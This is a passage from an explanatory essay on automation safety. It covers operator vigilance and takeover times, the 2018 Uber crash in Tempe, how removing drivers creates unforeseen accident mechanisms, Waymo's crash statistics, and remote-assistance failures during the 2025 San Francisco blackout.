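In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account from industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to replace them with automation. Operators are left with only the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which often include dealing with abnormal conditions.

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, though people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

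Operators may also become complacent and stop trying to watch, because the automation has always worked. More reliable automation makes this worse. Suppose one van needs its supervisor to intervene every 100 km and another every 10,000 km. The first supervisor is regularly reminded that her job matters, while the second may work for months without a reminder, and all her experience suggests that she can safely look away.

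Bainbridge points out that physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of when to act and how strongly, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may control the plant like a novice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and then swings back and forth around the target. The out-of-practice expert may also be unable to tell whether the plant is responding strangely because of the fault or their own clumsy correction.

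A standby operator's picture of the plant also goes out of date. Operators of manually controlled plants would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were building up a set of predictions, which takes longer than reading the dials. Similarly, a driver knows that the cyclist ahead has been wobbling and that the car behind is too close, but a supervisor who has just looked up doesn't. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a tyre is slowly losing air, the software may correct the steering a little more each minute, and the supervisor will feel nothing until the software can't correct any further.

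When she takes over, something is probably wrong with the van, so she needs more skill than usual but has less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most investment in training. Bainbridge also worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills gained from years of manual control, which later generations wouldn't have. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews case studies from three fields and finds that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain.

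### Experiments on automation failure

Bainbridge's argument rested mostly on observation and existing research. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested part of it with a navigation task. Participants made decisions with help from an expert system (a program that applies stored rules), which then failed. Those with poorer situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening) took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control they had kept beforehand made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people who receive a machine's conclusions don't absorb a situation as well as people who have to reach their own.

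The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom published the meta-analysis in 2014, summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Its main finding is that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

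The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and compared this order with the order of the results. It used Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of conditions. If the more automated condition has the higher score in $C$ pairs and the lower score in $D$ pairs, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A value of 1 means that the score always rises with automation, and −1 means that it always falls.

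| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Endsley and Kiris's experiment is among the strongest cases, with a τ of −0.84 for performance after the breakdown. Three of the nine experiments found no effect on this measure. Tau also shows only the direction of a result, so a designer can't use these figures to estimate whether a fully automated system would delay its operator by half a second or ten seconds.

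The effect looked much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. τ was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. This fits the idea that choosing an action keeps people involved. But the individual results imply that only two of the six experiments contributed to the −0.90, so it is weak evidence for a sharp boundary between the two kinds of automation.

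### The nuclear control room

Most participants in these experiments were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same effect in licensed nuclear operating crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. More automation didn't make them worse at handling failures, and the expected change in workload didn't appear.

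Wickens and colleagues reply that this experiment didn't test their claim. Their most important objection is that the automation kept working in the failure scenario. The automation was a computerised system that helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and the fault was a plant valve that didn't close. It isn't surprising that a working aid didn't make this fault harder for crews to manage. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong advice.

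The two sides also measured situation awareness differently. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators which plant parameters were important at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference in handling failures, and that it didn't measure routine performance. The crews did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

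These objections are strong, but they don't show that the lumberjack effect holds for professionals in complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so a trend found in simple tasks may not carry over. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open.

More automation therefore doesn't seem to make people worse in every emergency. Automation that keeps working may help experts deal with a fault elsewhere. The evidence of harm is stronger for cases where the automation itself fails and someone has to resume its work, although most of it comes from novices. The van's supervisor is in this second situation, and she has less to do than the nuclear crews, who were working through procedures during the experiment.

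### How long drivers take to respond

Driving experiments measure the delay directly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a stimulus, such as an alarm or a road hazard, to the driver's first intervention by braking, steering or pressing a button.

The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. People generally take over faster when they have less time, so this doesn't mean the drivers needed 20 seconds.

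Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, rather than less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| A hands-free visual task, rather than no task | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, rather than none | −0.58 s |
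| Second takeover, rather than the first | −1.00 s |

The overall mean is longer than the 2.3 seconds available to the van's supervisor in the earlier example, and she would probably take longer still. In 486 of the 520 cases, the system asked the driver to take over, whereas a supervisor often has to notice the software's mistake without being asked. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where participants had usually come to take part in an experiment on automated driving. A driver who has just had one takeover is also about a second faster at the next, but a real supervisor may go months between them.

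An average also hides the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. The average and the spread of takeover times were closely correlated ($r = 0.82$), so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to widen the differences between drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that collisions are outliers in the distribution and that the meta-analysis measured how long drivers took, not how well they took over. By that measure, a driver who takes the wheel after one second but swerves into the next lane is counted as fast.

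Researchers disagree more about what drivers do before they have to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies, some of which found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation, though the evidence was inconsistent. Some studies also found that drivers' mental workload moved away from a suitable level, while others found it about the same as in manual driving. A designer who relies on the supervisor for safety still has to consider the least attentive supervisors as well as the typical one.

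### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, had one operator, who sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the automation and to take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds from the vehicle's data and a camera facing the operator. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

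| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at about 45 mph (72 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 s | Also classifies her as an unknown object and a bicyclist, without correctly predicting her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Determines that a collision is imminent but doesn't brake hard | Still looking down |
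| About 1 s | Continues | Looks up |
| 0.02 s | Continues | Starts steering left |
| 0 s | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The software tracked Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, investigators found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time it recognised the danger, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that situation, it was designed to rely on the operator rather than use emergency braking to reduce the force of the impact.

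This was a poor division of work. The operator had 1.2 seconds to brake, less than half the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' studies, when the vehicle could have started braking immediately. As a rough estimate, if the vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph at that point and had immediately braked at 6 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph.

At the same braking rate, an operator who saw Herzberg when the software first detected her would have had nearly four seconds before having to brake. In the dark, a person might have seen her later than the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The actual operator was slow only in noticing Herzberg, and began to steer about one second after looking up.

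The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. The NTSB called this kind of prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The half-hour limit on vigilance doesn't explain the crash, since she had been operating the vehicle for only about 19 minutes.

Uber had removed or neglected several protections against operator inattention. It had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one, five months before the crash according to a Bloomberg report cited in Streetsblog USA's *Uber's software flaws led to fatal crash* (2019). A tablet had made the automation simpler to monitor, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and left nobody to notice when she stopped watching. The company could review recordings from the inward-facing camera but rarely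 did. During tests, it switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed the company's failures, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The operator neglected her job, but if supervising automation typically causes distraction, the company should have expected it in some of its operators and designed the tests accordingly.

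After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its vehicles, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available while the automation was driving. These measures are sensible, but a camera can detect only where operators are looking. They may watch the road without thinking about it, much as Bainbridge's plant operators could write down numbers without noticing them.

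### Keep the person active, or stop relying on a fast rescue

Designers can keep operators involved by giving them enough real work. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets while pilots decided whether to release a weapon. The pilots responded faster to a monitoring task than when the automation did everything. Similarly, the software in a van could warn of hazards and assist with braking while a person keeps driving.

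The work given to operators has to matter, however. Bainbridge rejects adding artificial failures to keep them alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. She also cites a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and then had to check the computer's as well.

A middle level of automation doesn't avoid the problem either. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels as a way to keep people involved. The later meta-analysis found no threshold below which designers could add automation without some disadvantage after a failure. Keeping a person active therefore means giving up some of the benefits of automation, including the option of running the van with nobody aboard.

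Practice may preserve operators' skills, but it won't make them pay attention at the right moment. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that isn't possible. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she held that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

The other response is to stop relying on people to intervene quickly. Bainbridge thought that people could shut down a process manually if they could safely take several minutes to work out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she held that a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost, and that engineers shouldn't build the system if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

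A van at 20 m/s is in the second group. A supervisor may still be worth having aboard, because she will sometimes catch a problem that nobody listed. But the hazard analysis should assume that she won't prevent a collision that develops in a few seconds, unless the designers can show that she will be attentive and quick enough. Under ISO 26262, the hazard would then be rated C3, difficult or impossible to control, even with her behind the wheel.

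## How accidents nobody foresaw arise when the operator is removed

A designer who can't rely on the supervisor to prevent a fast collision may remove her from the van. This eliminates her lapses, but it can also create accident mechanisms that are missing from the hazard analysis. It can do so in at least five ways, and a single accident may involve several of them.

### Five routes to a novel accident mechanism

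The operator may have been preventing accidents in ways nobody recorded, like the driver who used to glance under his van. Suppose the van delivers linen to a hospital. Its drivers always stopped two metres short of the end of the marked bay, because an ambulance parked in front needs room to open its rear doors. The driverless van fills the whole bay, so an ambulance crew can't get a patient out. Alexander and colleagues suspect that engineers systematically misunderstand what people do at work. They cite the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who blames a preference for numbers and experiments over close observation of people doing their jobs.

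Engineers also add functions to do the operator's work, and these can interact. Suppose one function unlocks a driverless van's doors whenever it gets stuck, so rescuers can reach inside. Another makes the van creep forward if it is blocking a fire engine. Both pass their tests. At a house fire, a firefighter opens the unlocked door and leans in just as the van begins to move. A driver would have seen him. With $n$ added functions, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might interact, so ten functions make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Functions might also interact three at a time.

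Vans that run the same software may all make the same mistake at once, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. Suppose a council repaints its bus lanes with more reflective paint, and the software interprets the edge of the paint as a kerb. Every van that reaches a bus lane stops beside it, and several block the road outside the fire station. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a real case in Wuhan, China, where a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. One advantage of identical machines is that engineers can correct a shared flaw in all of them with a single update.

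Some events happen too quickly for anyone to notice, and designers can automate responses only to events they have listed. Suppose each van that brakes hard warns the vans behind, which brake as a precaution and send their own warnings. Within four seconds, a dozen vans have stopped on a fast road and a lorry has hit the last one. The first alert appears on the remote assistant's screen after the collision. Drivers in those vans would have seen a clear road ahead, and most would have kept going.

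A system can also stay in a wrong state for weeks because nobody is looking. Suppose a technician switches off a van's rear sensor to clean it and forgets to switch it back on. The software doesn't count a sensor under maintenance as faulty, so it reports nothing. A driver would have noticed the missing beep the first time he reversed. The driverless van runs for three weeks with the sensor off, until somebody walks behind it while it is reversing and it fails to detect them.

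In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) argue that a system that decides independently of people can have hazards, or causes of hazards, that an equivalent human-controlled system doesn't have. One reason they give is that the machine lacks a person's understanding of the real world. For instance, a van that has not malfunctioned might choose a street because it is empty, without recognising that the residents have left because of a gas leak.

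### Why careful designers still miss accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that unforeseen accidents are inevitable in some systems. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so nobody can pause the process to work out what is wrong. Small failures then combine and spread. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

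Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light led the operators to think it was shut. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood the state of the plant for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. A fault can therefore persist even when people are monitoring the system. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, disputes Perrow's view that the accident was inevitable. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

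Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves, as the van's door-unlocking function did. Removing the driver may also tighten the coupling. Perrow wrote that people in a loosely coupled system can improvise a substitute or a delay when something breaks, but the designers of a tightly coupled system have to provide these in advance.

High-reliability researchers, beginning with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. Perrow had argued that complexity requires decentralised decisions, so that people on the spot can respond, while tight coupling requires central control, and that an organisation can't have both. The researchers found both on American aircraft carriers. Officers gave the orders in routine work, but when the pace rose,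 whoever knew most about the problem took charge, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews also trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. No weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but he found so many close calls that he thought the evidence favoured Perrow's theory.

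The high-reliability reply is only partly reassuring about a driverless van, because most of what high-reliability organisations did relied on skilled people close to the work. The fleet's engineers can still investigate near misses and encourage staff to report mistakes, but nobody is in the van to stop it when something feels wrong.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, disagrees with both schools. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, designers, operators and software must all keep the system within limits she calls safety constraints, and accidents happen when their control is inadequate, even if no component fails. She has used the example of Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors produced a brief signal when the landing legs unfolded, and the software registered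 this as touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still well above the surface. The sensors were known to produce such signals, and the software did what its specification required.

In Leveson's terms, removing the operator removes a controller, along with the information the operator gathered and her understanding of what the van was doing. Something else has to enforce every constraint that the operator enforced, including any she never thought about. Leveson is more optimistic than Perrow, since engineers can search for missing constraints before an accident. She also objects that the high-reliability school confuses reliability with safety. The lander, for example, was destroyed by parts that were reliable in the sense that they worked as specified.

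The sociologist John Downer is less optimistic about what engineers can find in advance. In *737-Cabriolet* (2011), he describes epistemic accidents, which happen because a belief that engineers had good reason to hold turns out to be false. His main case is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small hole that would release the pressure safely, but many tiny cracks around the rivets joined up.

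Epistemic accidents don't require complexity or tight coupling. They are more likely with new technology because engineers have had less experience to test their beliefs against. They can also recur until somebody corrects the mistaken belief, whereas one of Perrow's unlucky combinations is unlikely to happen twice. For example, the maker of a driverless van might conclude from extensive tests that the van's camera and radar never fail together. If a developer covers an office block in mirrored metal that interferes with both, every van that passes the building is at risk.

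Each theory fits some of the five routes better than others. Perrow's explains the interacting functions and the chain of braking vans, while Leveson's better explains the hospital bay and the rear sensor. Downer's explains how a shared flaw can survive good testing. If he is right, some accidents will remain unforeseen until they happen, even after an excellent search for missing constraints.

### An illustrative calculation

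A driverless fleet may have more unforeseen accidents and still have fewer accidents overall. Suppose a small fleet encounters 100 dangerous situations a year that its designers foresaw and 2 that they didn't. Its operators mishandle 5% of the foreseen situations and 10% of the unforeseen ones, and each mishandled situation causes one accident. The expected number of accidents is

$$100 \times 0.05 + 2 \times 0.10 = 5.2.$$

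Now suppose the maker removes the operators. The software mishandles only 1% of the foreseen situations. But the five routes double the number of unforeseen situations to 4, and the software mishandles all of them:

$$100 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 1 = 5.$$

The total hardly changes, but unforeseen situations now account for 80% of the accidents, up from about 4%. Perfecting the software's handling of foreseen situations can then prevent only one of the five remaining accidents.

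These numbers are invented, and different ones give very different results.

| Change to the assumptions | Accidents with operators | Accidents without operators | Unforeseen share without operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.2 | 5 | 80% |
| 1,000 foreseen situations instead of 100 | 50.2 | 14 | 29% |
| The driverless vans avoid an accident in 3 of the 4 unforeseen situations by stopping | 5.2 | 2 | 50% |
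| 10 unforeseen situations without operators instead of 4 | 5.2 | 11 | 91% |
| Operators mishandle only 1% of foreseen situations | 1.2 | 5 | 80% |

Removing the operator is clearly safer if foreseen dangers are very common or if stopping resolves most unforeseen ones. It is clearly less safe if the new design creates many unforeseen situations or if operators already handled foreseen dangers about as well as the software does. The original assumption that the software mishandles every unforeseen situation is rather pessimistic, since the software can often stop a van safely without identifying the problem.

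Removing people may prevent few accidents even if, as supporters of automation often argue, people cause most of them. In the first calculation, the operators mishandled every situation that led to an accident, so an investigator could have blamed people for all 5.2 accidents. Yet removing the operators reduced the total by only 0.2. Accident records include the situations that people mishandled and leave out the roughly 97 that they handled well. There is still good reason to expect fewer accidents in foreseen situations without people. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), points out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. But only a comparison of accident rates with and without operators can show whether removing them reduces accidents overall.

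### The crash record of driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, provides most of the evidence because it publishes the distance its cars travel without a human driver. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people often don't report crashes. The researchers therefore read the reports from all the driverless-car companies and excluded the 78% of crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would not have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of the remaining crashes.

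In 2025, Waymo's own researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers covering 56.7 million miles, which Waymo has since extended to 220.6 million. Waymo takes the human crash rates from police records and adjusts them to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also increases the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) gives a newer figure from the company.

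*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company with automated driving systems (ADS). It uses a language model to classify the companies' written descriptions.

| Source | Driverless exposure | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million Waymo miles, 2021–2024 | 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to the police |
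| Waymo | 220.6 million miles, to March 2026 | Human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways | 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths; 82% fewer with any injury |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, citing Waymo | 271 million miles, to June 2026 | Human drivers in the same cities | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths |
| Jang | 456 or 576 crashes, depending on the definition of driverless, 2021–2024 | National sample of police-reported crashes | Smaller shares of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes while turning across another vehicle's path |

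The reduction in ordinary crashes is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval in Teoh and colleagues' study runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Waymo's cars hit another car from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, though this figure comes from only two crashes. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this figure comes from only three crashes, and its interval runs from a large reduction to nearly four times the human rate.

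The choice of comparison group can greatly change the estimated human crash rate. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 7.25 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Their rate is lower partly because they include Oakland and other surrounding areas and don't add unreported crashes. They also count fewer of Waymo's crashes because they leave out minor ones. Across all cities, both comparisons still find that Waymo has about 80% fewer injury crashes, which makes the result more convincing.

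Driverless cars' crashes cause fewer injuries partly because the cars often travel empty. Nobody was aboard in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Jang finds that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison injured somebody, against 66% of the human drivers' crashes. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people aboard is a real benefit, but Alexander and colleagues describe it as a risk budget that designers can use only once, for instance to allow less operator control, and they worry that people try to use it repeatedly.

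These results may not apply to other companies or places. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise, which has since ended its driverless service, had a higher crash rate in San Francisco than Waymo. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues also point out that having a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't make a service "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

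None of these studies measures how many crashes had novel mechanisms. Jang's results suggest that removing the driver changes the mix of crashes as well as their number, although the turning result depends partly on how accurately the language model classified the crashes. But the crash categories come from crashes between ordinary cars, so if the vans in the earlier example set off a chain of braking, researchers would record a rear-end collision.

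### Rare events that affect many vehicles

In response to the objection that its cars haven't driven far enough, Waymo points out that statistical confidence depends mainly on how many crashes the smaller group has had and how large the difference between the groups is. This is a good answer for common crashes but a weaker one for severe crashes, which, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains, are rarer and take more miles to measure. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had no fatal crashes about a third of the time.

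Waymo calculates its margins of error with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that crashes happen independently. If one software flaw causes 50 correlated crashes in an hour, they are closer to one event than to 50, so the true uncertainty is wider than the calculated margins.

Miles are also a poor measure of exposure to such events. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without hurting anyone. It has crossed a huge number of ordinary junctions but been through only five citywide power cuts. Even if each power cut had a 45% chance of leading to an injury, the chance of no injuries in five would be about 5% ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$), so this record can't rule out a very high risk per power cut. A software update can also introduce a flaw that wasn't there during most of those miles.

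Still, Waymo estimates that its cars had 707 fewer injury crashes over 220.6 million miles than human drivers would have had, so a shared failure would have had to cause more than 700 additional injury crashes over that distance to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely for taxis on city streets, where a stopped car usually hurts nobody. But 700 injuries in one afternoon could overwhelm a city's hospitals, while the same number spread over several years would not, and the average crash rate would be the same in both cases.

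## Driverless taxis: how remote help and automatic stopping fail

When the software in a driverless taxi can't handle a situation, the car can send a question to a remote assistant or automatically move to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Both methods have failed on public roads, even though each is partly a backup for the other. A car that gets no answer can stop, and a stopped car can request help to get moving again.

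### From a question to an answer

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance worked. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. Waymo's letter is detailed enough to follow a request for assistance from start to finish.

Suppose a fallen branch half blocks a street, and the software in a Waymo taxi can't determine whether the car may cross the centre line, so it sends a request for help. The software sometimes also sends a request as an extra check when it could confidently continue. A dispatch system assigns the request to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of question. She wasn't watching the car beforehand and may never have seen the street. She looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path around the branch. The software checks her suggestion against the latest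 sensor data and can delay or reject it. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The agent then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and about 250 milliseconds between a car and its centres in the Philippines. Waymo says that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software usually resolves the question before anyone replies.

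*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies, found that average one-way transmission delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. This delay matters much less when an agent only gives advice, because the car keeps steering and braking with its own sensors. The wait for a free agent can be far longer and depends on how often cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose.

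Aurora and Waymo plan for a lost connection. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if a remote specialist doesn't respond for any reason, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. A slow answer is harder to design for than a lost connection, because there is no obvious point when the car should stop waiting.

### Advice or remote driving

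Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. They served more than 3,000 cars in six American cities, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars, the number recalled that November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so the ratio has probably changed.

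On an ordinary day, 70 agents may be enough. Waymo was providing about 400,000 trips a week, or roughly 34 trips an hour for each agent. If every trip produced one request and each request took 30 seconds to answer, an agent would be busy for 17 minutes an hour. The request rate and answer time are assumptions, but they show how a small staff can seem more than sufficient until many cars need help at once.

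Waymo's agents can't drive the cars. The closest they come is using a tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move off the road at 2 mph (3 km/h) with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in its letter that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

Tesla lets its remote operators do more. According to Tesla's letter, they can give advice, change the car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. If all of that fails, an operator can take direct control. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when she takes over, and she can't drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it.

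The speed limit makes remote driving much more practical. The attentive remote driver in the earlier time budget needed 1.8 seconds before the brakes came on. At 10 mph, the car would cover 8 metres in that time and just under 2 metres more while braking. But an operator is most likely to need direct control in a tight space, with kerbs, barriers and parked cars well within 10 metres. There she would have to drive at closer to 2 mph, which would reduce the total stopping distance to less than 2 metres.

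If Waymo's software rejects every path an agent suggests, the car stays where it is until somebody fetches it. A Tesla operator can drive the car out, but her mistakes also affect its movement more directly. Markey had asked the seven companies to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, which might have helped to compare the two approaches. Motional reported none, Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality, and Tesla left the question out of its letter.

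### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the car also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it may proceed, and waits at the junction for the reply.

Waymo's first account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo also acknowledged that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog, and that the delays had added to congestion. It had introduced these requests during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

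Two days after the blackout, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) linked the stalled cars to a loss of contact with remote staff, since the outage also affected mobile networks. In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) instead described a surge in demand for remote help. Traffic signals began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and agents took longer to reply. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or recalling them to depots.

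According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This makes a general loss of contact unlikely, although some cars may have resumed driving without a reply to their requests.

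Other accounts have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts over 1,500 stalled cars. There were nearly two stops for each car in the area. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic, not dark signals, caused some of the stops.

Nobody has published how long the cars waited for answers. Waymo's representatives declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026 how long the cars had obstructed traffic. The 53 minutes cited in several reports is how long a 911 dispatcher spent on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called that hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

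SFCTA reports that, besides the traffic jams, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two of them.

The blackout therefore overloaded the telephone hotline as well as the remote agents. A firefighter who found a car in the way could call Waymo and ask for someone to move it, but had to wait in a queue too.

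### How a backlog grows

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If $n$ people each take $s$ seconds to deal with a request, they can clear $\mu = 60n/s$ requests a minute. When requests arrive at a faster rate $\lambda$, the number waiting after $t$ minutes is $(\lambda - \mu)t$, and a new request has to wait about

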